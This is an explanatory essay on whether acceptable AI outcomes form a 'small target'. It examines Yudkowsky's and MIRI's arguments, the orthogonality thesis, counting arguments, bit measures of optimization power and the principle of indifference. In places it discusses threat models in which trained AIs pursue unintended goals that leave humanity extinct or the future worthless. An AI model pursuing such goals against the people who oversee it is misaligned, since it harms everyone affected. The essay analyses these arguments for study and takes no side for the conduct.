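# How narrow is the target of acceptable outcomes, and measured against which distribution?

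## What does it mean to call good outcomes a small target?

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that good futures are a tiny fraction of possible futures, and that an AI will therefore bring about a bad one unless its makers aim it with great precision. The best-known proponent of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some versions of the view concern arrangements of matter, others concern the goals an AI could have, and not all of them include a claim about what is likely.

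### The claim from 2008 to 2025

The idea of a space of possible minds is older than the argument. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984, as Yampolskiy notes in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) maps that space as a sphere. In this map, all humans fit into "a tiny little dot". Transhuman minds surround the dot, posthuman minds surround those, and the rest of the sphere holds every other possible mind, including AIs too odd to count as posthuman.

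Yudkowsky concluded only that people should stop generalising about what "AIs" will do. Even if we consider only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits (zeros and ones), there are roughly two to the trillionth power of them. A statement that all of them do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a statement that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. This doesn't make a friendly AI improbable, since "some mind is friendly" has just as many chances to be true as "some mind is hostile".

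A year later, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made a claim about odds, writing that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time.

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) describes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose utility function is "randomly generated". A utility function gives every outcome a score, and an agent with one acts to get the highest score it can. MIRI argues that people would find no value in whatever this superintelligence made of the galaxy, because a random utility function would be unlikely to favour a varied civilisation of sentient beings.

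In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, drop the random function and write about AIs that companies train. *IABIED Book Review*, an assessment for readers of the forum LessWrong, quotes the book's key claim that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". In the section of the book's online supplement titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call caring about humans in the right way "a small, narrow target". They add that it is possible to hit, but they expect a rushed attempt to miss.

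The 2008 essay on minds describes what could exist, the 2013 text describes what a random draw would yield, and the 2025 book predicts what real machines will want. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### The four parts of the claim

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Of all the ways to arrange those atoms, almost none is a car, and fewer still are a car as good as the Corolla. This claim involves a space (the arrangements), an acceptable set (those at least as good as a Corolla, by a driver's preferences) and a measure (count every arrangement equally). The car also has a generating process, in which Toyota's designers and factories picked this arrangement.

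An outcome space is the set of all outcomes under consideration, at a stated level of detail. The level of detail determines how many outcomes there are. The same future could be one of two outcomes, "humanity survives" and "humanity does not", or one of unimaginably many if each outcome specifies the position of every atom in the solar system.

The **acceptable set** is the target, meaning the outcomes that count as good enough by a stated standard. That standard has changed over time. *Value is Fragile* requires a future of real worth, whereas Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) requires only "a significant chance of there being any survivors", which many more futures would satisfy.

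The acceptable set has a shape as well as a size, so two targets of the same size can differ greatly in how much is lost by a near miss. Yudkowsky's word "fragile" describes this second property. MIRI's 2013 text compares human values to a telephone number, because dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. On a dartboard, by contrast, a dart that lands near the bullseye still scores.

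A **measure** is a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. The simplest such rule is counting, but it fails when the space is infinite, and Yampolskiy argues that the number of possible minds is infinite. (Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the count finite again.) A more general tool is a probability distribution, which is a measure whose total is 1. It is like one kilogram of sand spread over the space, evenly or in heaps, where the size of a set is the weight of the sand on it. The reference distribution is the spread of sand someone has in mind when they call a target small, whether or not they describe it.

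Bits are a convenient unit for very small probabilities. Cutting the space into two equally probable halves and keeping one narrows it by 1 bit. Ten such cuts narrow it by 10 bits, to one part in 1,024, and twenty narrow it to about one part in a million. In general, a target of probability p has a narrowness of log2(1/p) bits.

The trillion bits in the 2008 essay are a different quantity, the length of a mind's description. The size of a space alone does not determine how small a target within it is. Suppose a property of a mind depended on only one of those trillion binary digits. Half of all trillion-digit minds would have the property, so the target would be 1 bit narrow. If the property required fifty particular digits to take exact values, the target would be 50 bits narrow, even if the space were a thousand times larger.

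An estimate can depend heavily on an unstated measure, as an example from Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008) shows. The example concerns how long a self-improving AI on ordinary processors would take to become vastly more capable. Yudkowsky suggests that it will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations (less than a week) or more than 10^19 (more than a century), since the region in between "isn't all that wide a target". On a scale that gives each factor of ten equal room, that region covers only four steps. On an ordinary calendar, it covers about a century and a half, while everything below it covers six days. Yudkowsky calls this a naive version of the estimate, and it serves as an illustration, but the answer comes from the choice of scale.

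In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, one reader objected that the essay's central claim was "not even properly defined" without a specified enumeration of utility functions, though it might well be true if the enumeration listed the shortest functions first. Another replied that "vast majority" needs a measure that reflects how minds arise, which would give a mutation that drives out its rival far more weight than the rival.

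Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, supplies the missing rule. It treats each utility function U as a computer program and gives it a weight of 2^(-K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a function that takes 10 more bits to write down is 1,024 times less probable. The entry allows for refinements, such as preventing extremely simple programs from getting nearly all the weight. It distinguishes a random utility function from that of a randomly chosen agent that actually exists, and from one that gives every outcome an independent random score, which nobody could optimise for. This definition makes the 2013 claim definite, and makes it plain that the claim is about an imaginary draw.

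The **generating process** is whatever actually produces the outcome or the AI, such as physics, a society, or a training run. It has its own probability distribution, which may look nothing like the reference distribution. The two are identical in a fair lottery and about as different as they can be in a car factory.

The versions of the claim differ in which parts they supply:

| Version | Space | Acceptable set | Measure | Generating process |
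|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* | Minds describable in a trillion bits | None named | Equal count | None named |
| MIRI, read with Arbital | Utility functions | Those whose pursuit yields something worthwhile | More weight for shorter programs | An imaginary draw from that measure |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Preferences of a mature AI | Preferences aligned with ours | Unstated | Training, of any kind |

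### Outcomes, goals and parameters

The literature moves freely between three spaces, and the same target can have a different size in each.

The space of outcomes contains every way the world could turn out. Good futures are a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, as are futures full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal, and any other futures with a definite character. If every arrangement counts equally, nearly all the weight falls on featureless mess, and the small size of the good set doesn't show that paperclips are more likely than good futures.

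The space of goals consists of things an AI might want. Powerful agents turn short goals into very detailed outcomes, so a target that is minute among outcomes can be much larger among goals. MIRI's 2013 text holds that human preferences take a great deal of information to write down, which would make them very improbable under Arbital's weighting. It also discusses avoiding this problem with an AI whose goal is to work out what people would want, instead of one that follows a list. The 2025 supplement similarly concedes that loading all human values into an AI is no harder than giving it a goal that "points at" humanity and at what humans are trying to do. It calls this a "pipe dream" with current training methods, but the reason it gives is now the methods rather than the number of human values.

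The supplement argues that the target stays narrow even among AIs that care about people a little. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold civilisation to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. These examples show that a friendly-sounding goal has many bad readings, but not how probable each one is. A process that favoured the ordinary reading could make all the others rare.

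The third space is that of parameters, the long list of numbers that determines what a neural network does. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Gyges observes in *Counting Arguments and AI* that a network drawn at random from this space is untrained and outputs nothing, or white noise. It does not scheme or make paperclips. If "acceptable" means only "does not kill anyone", almost all of parameter space is acceptable. If it means "highly capable and good for people", the acceptable part is tiny, but so is the part that is highly capable and bad for people. Someone worried about capable AIs needs to know the ratio between those two tiny parts, which cannot be worked out from the size of the whole space.

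An invented example shows how the same target can differ in size depending on whether the draw is from outcomes, goals or parameter settings. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all weighted equally, and only one is acceptable. Among outcomes, the target is 10 bits narrow. Now suppose that an AI can have only four goals, one of which leads to the acceptable outcome. Among goals, the target is 2 bits narrow. Finally, suppose that 900 of 1,000 possible parameter settings give the AI that goal. Among parameter settings, the target is about 0.15 bits narrow, and a random draw hits it nine times in ten. The sizes differ because several settings can give the same goal and some outcomes may follow from no goal at all.

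### From "small" to "we will probably miss"

Corollas are an infinitesimal fraction of possible arrangements, yet a factory can reliably make them. Yudkowsky addresses this point in *Optimization* by responding to the creationist argument that atoms shaken in a box would never fall together into a rabbit. He agrees that they wouldn't, but says the creationists' calculation leaves out natural selection, which made the rabbit by keeping useful mutations over billions of years.

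Let p be the target's share under the reference distribution, and q the probability that the process generating outcomes lands in the target. Calling the target small is a claim about p. To conclude that we will probably miss it, which is a claim about q, we must also assume that the process is not biased towards the target by nearly enough to make up for its small size.

That premise is easy to miss. The orthogonality thesis holds only that it is possible for an agent of any intelligence to have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* stresses that the thesis is about the space of possible designs, not about which AI a researcher would want to build. But *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and on that reading the thesis would imply that alignment is extremely unlikely.

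Writers have supplied the missing premise in at least two ways. One is to appeal to ignorance. A reply in the thread under *Value is Fragile* compares hoping for a good future to hoping that a randomly chosen lottery ticket will win: "big space, small target, poor aim". *IABIED Book Review* also uses a lottery to explain how a person can know almost nothing about the result and still be sure of losing. This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The principle is safe for a lottery because the organisers build the machine to favour no number. But AI developers design training to favour some behaviour over the rest, so "poor aim" needs its own evidence. Gyges and other critics call the inference from size alone a counting argument and reject it.

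The other way is to argue that training itself favours the wrong preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in the supplement to their book, under the heading *Orthogonality*. They write that the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover how hard a given goal is to instil, and that any method of growing an AI makes some preferences easier to instil than others. They are pessimistic because they think gradient descent makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences disproportionately easy to instil. In his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their supporting argument that you can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from knowing how selection or training shaped it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, sucralose, or sex with contraception.

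This argument depends much less on the size of the space, and its examples don't look much like random draws. People like sucralose because it tastes sweet, and sweetness used to signal calories, so natural selection came close to its target and missed in a particular direction. If AI training errs in the same way, trained AIs will want things close to what their designers intended. To conclude that the future would still be worthless, Yudkowsky and Soares need the point of the telephone number example, that a small error is no better than a large one.

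## How is the smallness of a target measured in bits?

The narrowness of a target is a property of a set of outcomes fixed in advance, whereas Yudkowsky's measure in bits, **optimization power**, scores an outcome that has already occurred.

### The bits of an outcome

Yudkowsky defined optimization power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The definition needs a measure on the outcome space and a ranking of the outcomes by the preferences of whatever is doing the steering. The calculation has four steps:

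1. Put all the outcomes in order of preference.
2. Take the measure of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved.
3. Divide it by the measure of the whole space.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the result.

If the measure is a probability distribution P, the whole space has measure 1 and the third step changes nothing. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log2 P(an outcome at least as good as x).

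*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of eight outcomes that count equally. The second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good and 2/8 is 1/4. The full scale looks like this:

| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| 2nd | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
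| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0.00 |

Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because the raw fractions can be extremely small. Randomly shuffling the letters of a book, for example, would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes the LessWrong wiki, which puts a one-in-a-million solution at 19.9 bits and says that matching it would take a million random tries. The post objects that "a million random tries" isn't rigorous. Random tries require a reference distribution to draw from. If the tries are independent draws from that distribution, the average number needed is a million, and the chance of a success within the first million is about 63%.

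Scores add across independent systems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states, one of them best. Solving one puzzle scores 3 bits, and solving two scores 6, since only one of the 64 joint states has both puzzles solved. The commenter found it odd that doing the same job twice should make the machine seem stronger, and proposed using "power" for its expected score on a single occasion.

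*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same average for an action with uncertain results. It multiplies each outcome's score by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds the products. An action with an equal chance of yielding the best or the worst of the eight outcomes scores (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 bits, while one that reliably yields the second best scores 2 bits.

A person who picks one of the eight outcomes at random scores 1.09 bits on average, and only a process that always produces the worst outcome averages zero. A score of about one bit therefore isn't evidence of an optimiser.

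### The bits of a fixed target

The narrowness of an acceptable set A is log2(1/P(A)) bits, regardless of which outcome occurs. If the best three of the eight outcomes are acceptable, the target is 1.42 bits narrow, even when an agent gets the best outcome and scores 3 bits. When the acceptable set is every outcome above some cutoff in the agent's own ranking, its narrowness equals the lowest score that counts as success.

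The two quantities differ when the agent's ranking isn't ours, so an AI can have enormous optimization power and still miss our target completely. Suppose an AI ranks the eight outcomes in exactly the reverse of our order and gets its favourite. It scores 3 bits by its own ranking but 0 by ours, because we rank all eight outcomes at least as high as the one it got.

The narrowness of a fixed set is also a **relative entropy** (or KL divergence), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The relative entropy of Q from P, written D(Q‖P), is the average of log2(Q(x)/P(x)) over outcomes x drawn from Q. Let Q be the reference distribution P restricted to the acceptable set A, which means removing all the probability outside A and dividing what is left by P(A) so that it totals 1. Each acceptable outcome is then 1/P(A) times as probable as before, so the logarithm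 is log2(1/P(A)) for all of them, and so is the average. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, state this identity in one line of a proof, using natural logarithms.

The outcomes need not be equally probable. If two acceptable outcomes have reference probabilities of 3/16 and 1/16, the set has probability 1/4. Restricting the distribution to that set makes each outcome four times as probable, raising the probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4, so the relative entropy is 2 bits.

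This identity gives narrowness a second meaning. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves that, of all the distributions certain to land in a set, the restricted one is closest to the original in relative entropy. If P_A is the restricted distribution and Q is any distribution that always lands in A, then

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_A) + log2(1/P(A)).

The narrowness of a target is the smallest departure from the reference distribution, measured in bits, that guarantees an acceptable outcome. For example, a process that always produces the best of eight equally probable outcomes departs from the reference distribution by 3 bits. If the best two outcomes were both acceptable, only 2 of those bits were necessary, and the third only selects between the two acceptable outcomes.

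### Yudkowsky's caveats

One of Yudkowsky's many qualifications to his definition is that the score is relative to "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". The score reflects how surprised you would be by the result if you believed that no optimiser was present. Counting all states equally is only one candidate for that measure.

He also thought that people tacitly use human ability as their baseline. A solution that comes to mind at once seems probable to them, so they aren't impressed when a machine finds an equally good one, even though a chimpanzee might never find it. In 2008 he gave this as one reason why many people saw no progress in AI. They were comparing a program's results with what is obvious to a human rather than with random noise.

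A commenter tested the measure with two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. That target is 9,999,999 bits narrow, yet a few lines of code can print a qualifying string. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice song. This target is less narrow because vastly more strings qualify, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a human reader easily sees the short program. For a searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed, the first task would be harder. Bits measure how hard a target is to hit by random draws from the reference distribution, and an agent that knows something about the problem may hit a very narrow target easily.

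The bit count can also mislead if someone chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome. After thirty coin tosses, anyone can claim that a mind wanted exactly the resulting string and exerted 30 bits to get it. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the bits needed to describe what the mind wants and how powerful it is. Supposing that there is a mind helps only if it shortens the description of events by more than that number of bits. A typical string of thirty tosses takes about 30 bits to specify, so the claim saves nothing.

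He conceded that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems. He offered the definition as an ideal, just as exact Bayesian updating (fully revising every probability after each new piece of evidence) is an ideal for reasoning.

### The tail-area objection

Yudkowsky wrote that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", since a highly optimised event is strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter replied that this looked like the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if nothing unusual is going on. Statisticians call this a tail area because it adds up the probability of everything from the observed result to the end of the distribution.

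Most of that area belongs to results that didn't occur. Suppose a coin gives five heads and then a tail. If the experimenter had planned to toss it six times, the probability of at least five heads from a fair coin is 0.11. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, the probability is 0.03. The tosses are the same in both cases, but the plan changes which other results count as "at least as extreme".

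The commenter argued that to judge whether an optimiser was at work, one should divide the probability of the actual event without optimisation by its probability with optimisation. If we know that any optimiser would deliver at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though a random draw does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

The commenter allowed that the measure might work if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits, but wanted that assumption stated. Even then, the tail area would exaggerate the evidence. Suppose an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 bits. It then has a 1/100 chance of landing between 10 and 11. If there are many finely graded outcomes, a random draw has a 1/2,048 chance of landing there. A score in that range therefore favours an optimiser by about 20 to 1, far less than the 1,024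 to 1 implied by the tail area.

None of this affects the narrowness of a target fixed in advance, because in that case we want to know the probability of landing anywhere in the set. But inferring a probable miss from a small target has a similar gap, since it leaves out the process that generates the outcome.

### Attempts to use utilities

A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better, but not by how much. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If you don't know how it is set, forcing it into the right position counts as 1 bit. A commenter pointed out that an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can't score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a shell of machinery around a star to make sure the coin is gone.

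*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a bare ranking can't settle which of two uncertain prospects is better. For example, it can't settle whether the second-best outcome for certain is preferable to a gamble between the best and the worst. Average bits do give an answer, but only by treating bits as a reward, and the reference distribution sets the gaps between outcomes regardless of anyone's preferences. This answer can be wrong. Suppose three equally probable outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The middle one for certain has a higher expected utility than a coin toss between the best and the worst (3 against 2), but the coin toss has a higher average in bits (0.79 against 0.58).

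One of Yudkowsky's caveats offers a partial remedy by ranking plans by expected utility and asking what share of all possible plans do at least as well. The sizes of the utility gaps between outcomes then affect how the plans rank. But this method requires a measure on plans as well as probabilities for their consequences, and it still doesn't show how much better one plan is than the next.

Using utilities directly is awkward because they have no natural zero or unit. They represent an agent's choices between gambles, and those choices stay the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number. A good score should stay the same too. Alex Altair once proposed a score based on the proportional growth of expected utility, which fails this test. A rise from 2 to 4 is a 100% increase, but if we add 100 to every utility, it becomes a rise from 102 to 104, an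 increase of about 2%.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid the problem by measuring utility relative to the worst outcome. It takes the expected utility above that minimum, under the default distribution, and finds the fraction that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of this fraction. Adding a constant to the utility function or rescaling it no longer changes the score, but changing the worst outcome does. The post criticizes this because anyone can make the score "arbitrarily low" by adding an imaginary outcome with a terrible utility and no chance of happening.

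The complaint is right about the sensitivity but wrong about its direction. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million, the best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits, which is what the ranking alone would give. The impossible outcome is so bad that the real ones are almost equally good by comparison, so the differences between their utilities barely affect the score. The formula also fails to meet the post's goal of giving the second best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the second best always scores zero.

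In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses codes to convert utilities into bits. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable states, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four signals for "q". Wentworth chooses a code that gives short descriptions to the worlds an agent wants. If the agent wants a house, turning a pile of lumber into one shortens the description of the world.

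A utility function u defines such a code by giving each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x). The description of x is then a constant minus u(x) bits long. For example, if the only three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, their descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. The expected length is the entropy of the world's actual distribution, which measures how unpredictable the world is, plus the relative entropy of that distribution from the one used to build the code. An agent that can't change the entropy can reduce the expected length only by bringing the actual distribution closer to the code's.

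The equivalence is exact, but the number of bits depends on an arbitrary scale, as Wentworth and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* both point out. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 changes none of the agent's choices, but it increases the difference in description length between the worst and best outcomes from 4 bits to 8. Wentworth's code is also based on what the agent wants rather than what would happen by default, so we can't infer from the length of a description how rare good outcomes are.

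In the comments, a reader imagined an agent that likes three quarters of 2^100 possible states. Limiting the world to those states reduces the description from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly the agent feels about the rest. Wentworth considered this desirable because such an agent has "a very large target to hit", so it is easy to satisfy, and satisfying it probably requires little sacrifice from others. The reader doubted that a reduction in bits corresponds to effort. Typing a hundred chosen digits selects one string out of 10^100, which is 332 bits. Becoming a trillionaire selects one net worth out of about 10^12, which is only 40 bits, though most people would find it considerably harder.

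The researchers behind *Towards Measures of Optimisation* later showed why a satisfactory formula is hard to find. They listed six conditions for a score that compares an action with a default:

- Small changes to the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number has no effect.
- Adding a constant to all utilities has no effect.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
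- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

Yudkowsky's formula fails the first, fourth and fifth of the six conditions. The researchers proved that any score meeting all six is the gain in expected utility over the default, expressed in some unit, such as the difference in utility between two particular outcomes. Such a score is well behaved, but it has nothing to do with bits and adds little to expected utility.

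Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, suggested a score that drops the condition on mixtures. It uses relative entropy to measure how much an action disturbs the default distribution. The score is the smallest disturbance that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The narrowness of a fixed set is a similar minimum, the smallest disturbance that would guarantee an outcome in the set.

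The score depends on the direction of the relative entropy. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally probable by default. The published formula uses the relative entropy of the default distribution from the new one, so an action that raises the probability of the good outcome to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits. An action that makes the good outcome certain scores infinity, because this relative entropy is infinite whenever the action rules out something that could have happened. The opposite direction, which is used for the narrowness of a set, gives scores of 0.19 bits and 1 bit.

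Altair came to think that optimization needs only a ranking of outcomes, and that utilities matter for agents who must choose between gambles. Measuring the narrowness of an acceptable set takes even less information than a ranking, because outcomes only have to be divided into acceptable and unacceptable. This division puts a future that just misses the standard in the same class as human extinction.

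## How much does the answer change when the measure changes?

Suppose a control room has ten switches and is in an acceptable state if the first three are on, whatever the position of the other seven. Of the 1,024 possible states, 128 are acceptable. If all states have equal weight, the target has a probability of 1/8, which makes it 3 bits narrow.

Nothing about the room requires giving every combination of switch settings equal weight. Somebody who has watched the room for years may know that each of the first three switches is on nine times in ten, independently of the others. In another room, each might be on only one time in a hundred. Somebody who knows nothing about switches may see two possibilities, "acceptable" and "not acceptable", and treat them as equally likely.

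| Reference distribution | Probability of the target | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 states equally probable | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| Each of the three switches on with probability 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.46 |
| Each of the three switches on with probability 0.01 | 0.000001 | 19.93 |
| "Acceptable" and "not acceptable" equally probable | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The target is the same 128 states in every row, but its highest probability is 729,000 times its lowest.

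The target's narrowness also depends on how the switches vary together, not only on how often each is on. Suppose each of the three is on half the time. If they are independent, the target is 3 bits narrow. If a single cable powers all three, so that they go on and off together, it is 1 bit narrow. If a safety device prevents all three from being on at once, the target has zero probability and is infinitely narrow.

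The answer can also change when some states are described in more detail than others. An eleventh switch would split every state in two and leave the target at 3 bits. But if the room also has a dial with 15 positions that works only when the first switch is off, each of the 512 states with that switch off becomes 15 states, and the total rises to 8,192. Only 128 are acceptable, so with equal weights the target is now 6 bits narrow. If the dial instead had seven positions and worked only when the first three switches were on, half of all states would be acceptable and the target would be 1 bit narrow. Either dial changes the answer even if nobody cares where it points. A writer who lists twenty ways for the future to go badly and one way for it to go well, and then counts them, narrows the target in the same way, by dividing the bad futures more finely than the good ones.

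### Indifference between listed alternatives

The principle of indifference, which seems to let us choose a measure without knowing anything about the process, can lead to contradictions. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, warned of this. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, so do black and blue. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

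A natural remedy is to apply the principle only to the most detailed list of possibilities. Two coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, but anyone who has studied coin tossing will split "one head" into two cases and give each of the four results a probability of 1/4. Norton replies that this is right for tossed coins because we know something about tossing. If the coins are rare ones in a collector's display, the collector has probably arranged them to show one head and one tail.

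In physics, the more detailed list of possibilities sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we want the probability that both are in the first. If we tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and the answer is 1/4. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three, and the answer is 1/3. If no two particles can share a state, the answer is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first. Physicists could not have worked this out just from not knowing which states the particles were in.

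Two ways of dividing up the same outcomes can give conflicting probabilities even when neither is more detailed. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, arranged in five rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has chosen one square, and we don't know how. If we are indifferent between the rows, each has a probability of 1/5. The top and bottom rows are single squares in the central column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But the board also has five columns, and if we are indifferent between them, the central column has a probability of only 1/5. The board looks the same when we turn it on its side, so we have no reason to prefer rows to columns.

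### Cubes and chords

A continuous scale has no most detailed list, because every interval divides into smaller ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If side lengths are spread evenly, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has a face of 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if face areas are spread evenly and 1/8 if volumes are. The target is therefore 1, 2 or 3 bits narrow, and it would be 100 bits narrow if the hundredth power of the side were spread evenly.

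Suppose a cube's side length is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The side is at most 1/2 exactly when the volume is at most 1/8, so the probability is 1/2 whichever way we describe the event. If the volume is spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the probability of that same event is 1/8. The probability changes because we chose a different quantity to spread evenly, not because we described the event differently.

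The most famous example comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in the 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circumference). How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? There are three standard answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose the other evenly along the circumference. The chord is long if the second end falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3, or 1.58 bits.
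- Choose a direction for the chord, then choose its distance from the centre evenly between zero and the radius. The chord is long if that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2, or 1 bit.
- Choose the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The chord is long if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4, or 2 bits.

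Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel traces the problem to how the principle works on a continuum. Each individual point has a probability of zero, so we have to give equal probabilities to sets of equal size, which requires a measure of size. Intervals of numbers have an obvious one, their length, but Shackel argues that sets of chords have no natural size, so we have to borrow one by matching chords with angles, distances or midpoints. This is a problem for using indifference to show how small a target is, because the principle needs a notion of size as an input.

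Picking the least informative distribution, the one with the highest entropy, avoids the choice of measure for a finite list, where it gives equal probabilities, but not for a continuous quantity, where the usual formula for entropy depends on the coordinates. An even spread of side lengths from zero to one foot has an entropy of 0 bits if we measure in feet, 3.58 bits in inches and −1.58 bits in yards. If we describe the same cubes by their volume in cubic feet, the entropy is −1.30 bits. Maximising entropy gives an even spread of sides if we describe the cubes by side length, and an even spread of volumes if we describe them by volume. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it compares a distribution with a second one, which somebody has to choose. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that maximising entropy handles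 the chord problem no better than indifference does, and that it creates a new paradox.

### Infinite lists and measure zero

An infinite list of separate possibilities has no uniform distribution. Psillos and Stergiou (2024) give a short proof in *Probability and Induction*. The probabilities must add up to 1, but if they are all equal, they add up to zero when each is zero and to infinity when each is above zero.

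The finite computer programs form an infinite list, so the goals they can express can't all have equal probability. Every workable weighting favors some goals over others, and Arbital's rule, which halves a goal's weight for each extra bit of program, is one of many. Measuring the acceptable share of longer and longer stretches of the list doesn't solve the problem, because the result can depend on the list's order. For example, the share of even numbers approaches a half if we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but a third if we list the same numbers as two odds followed by an even (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on).

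Shackel mentions that one could avoid the problem by dropping the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability of the whole. Each possibility could then have a probability of zero while the whole has a probability of 1. He considers dropping the rule a severe restriction on probability theory.

A set has measure zero when its probability is zero, which makes it infinitely narrow in bits, but it can still be hit. If side lengths are spread evenly, every exact length has measure zero, yet every cube has some exact length. A set of measure zero can also have infinitely many members. A circle has infinitely many diameters, but they all share one midpoint, so together they have measure zero when we choose midpoints evenly. Shackel regards this as a reason to reject the midpoint method. But the argument seems to count against the other two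 methods as well, since they also give diameters a probability of zero. A chord is a diameter only at one exact angle, or at a distance of exactly zero. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, excludes diameters from the problem, and all three answers stay the same.

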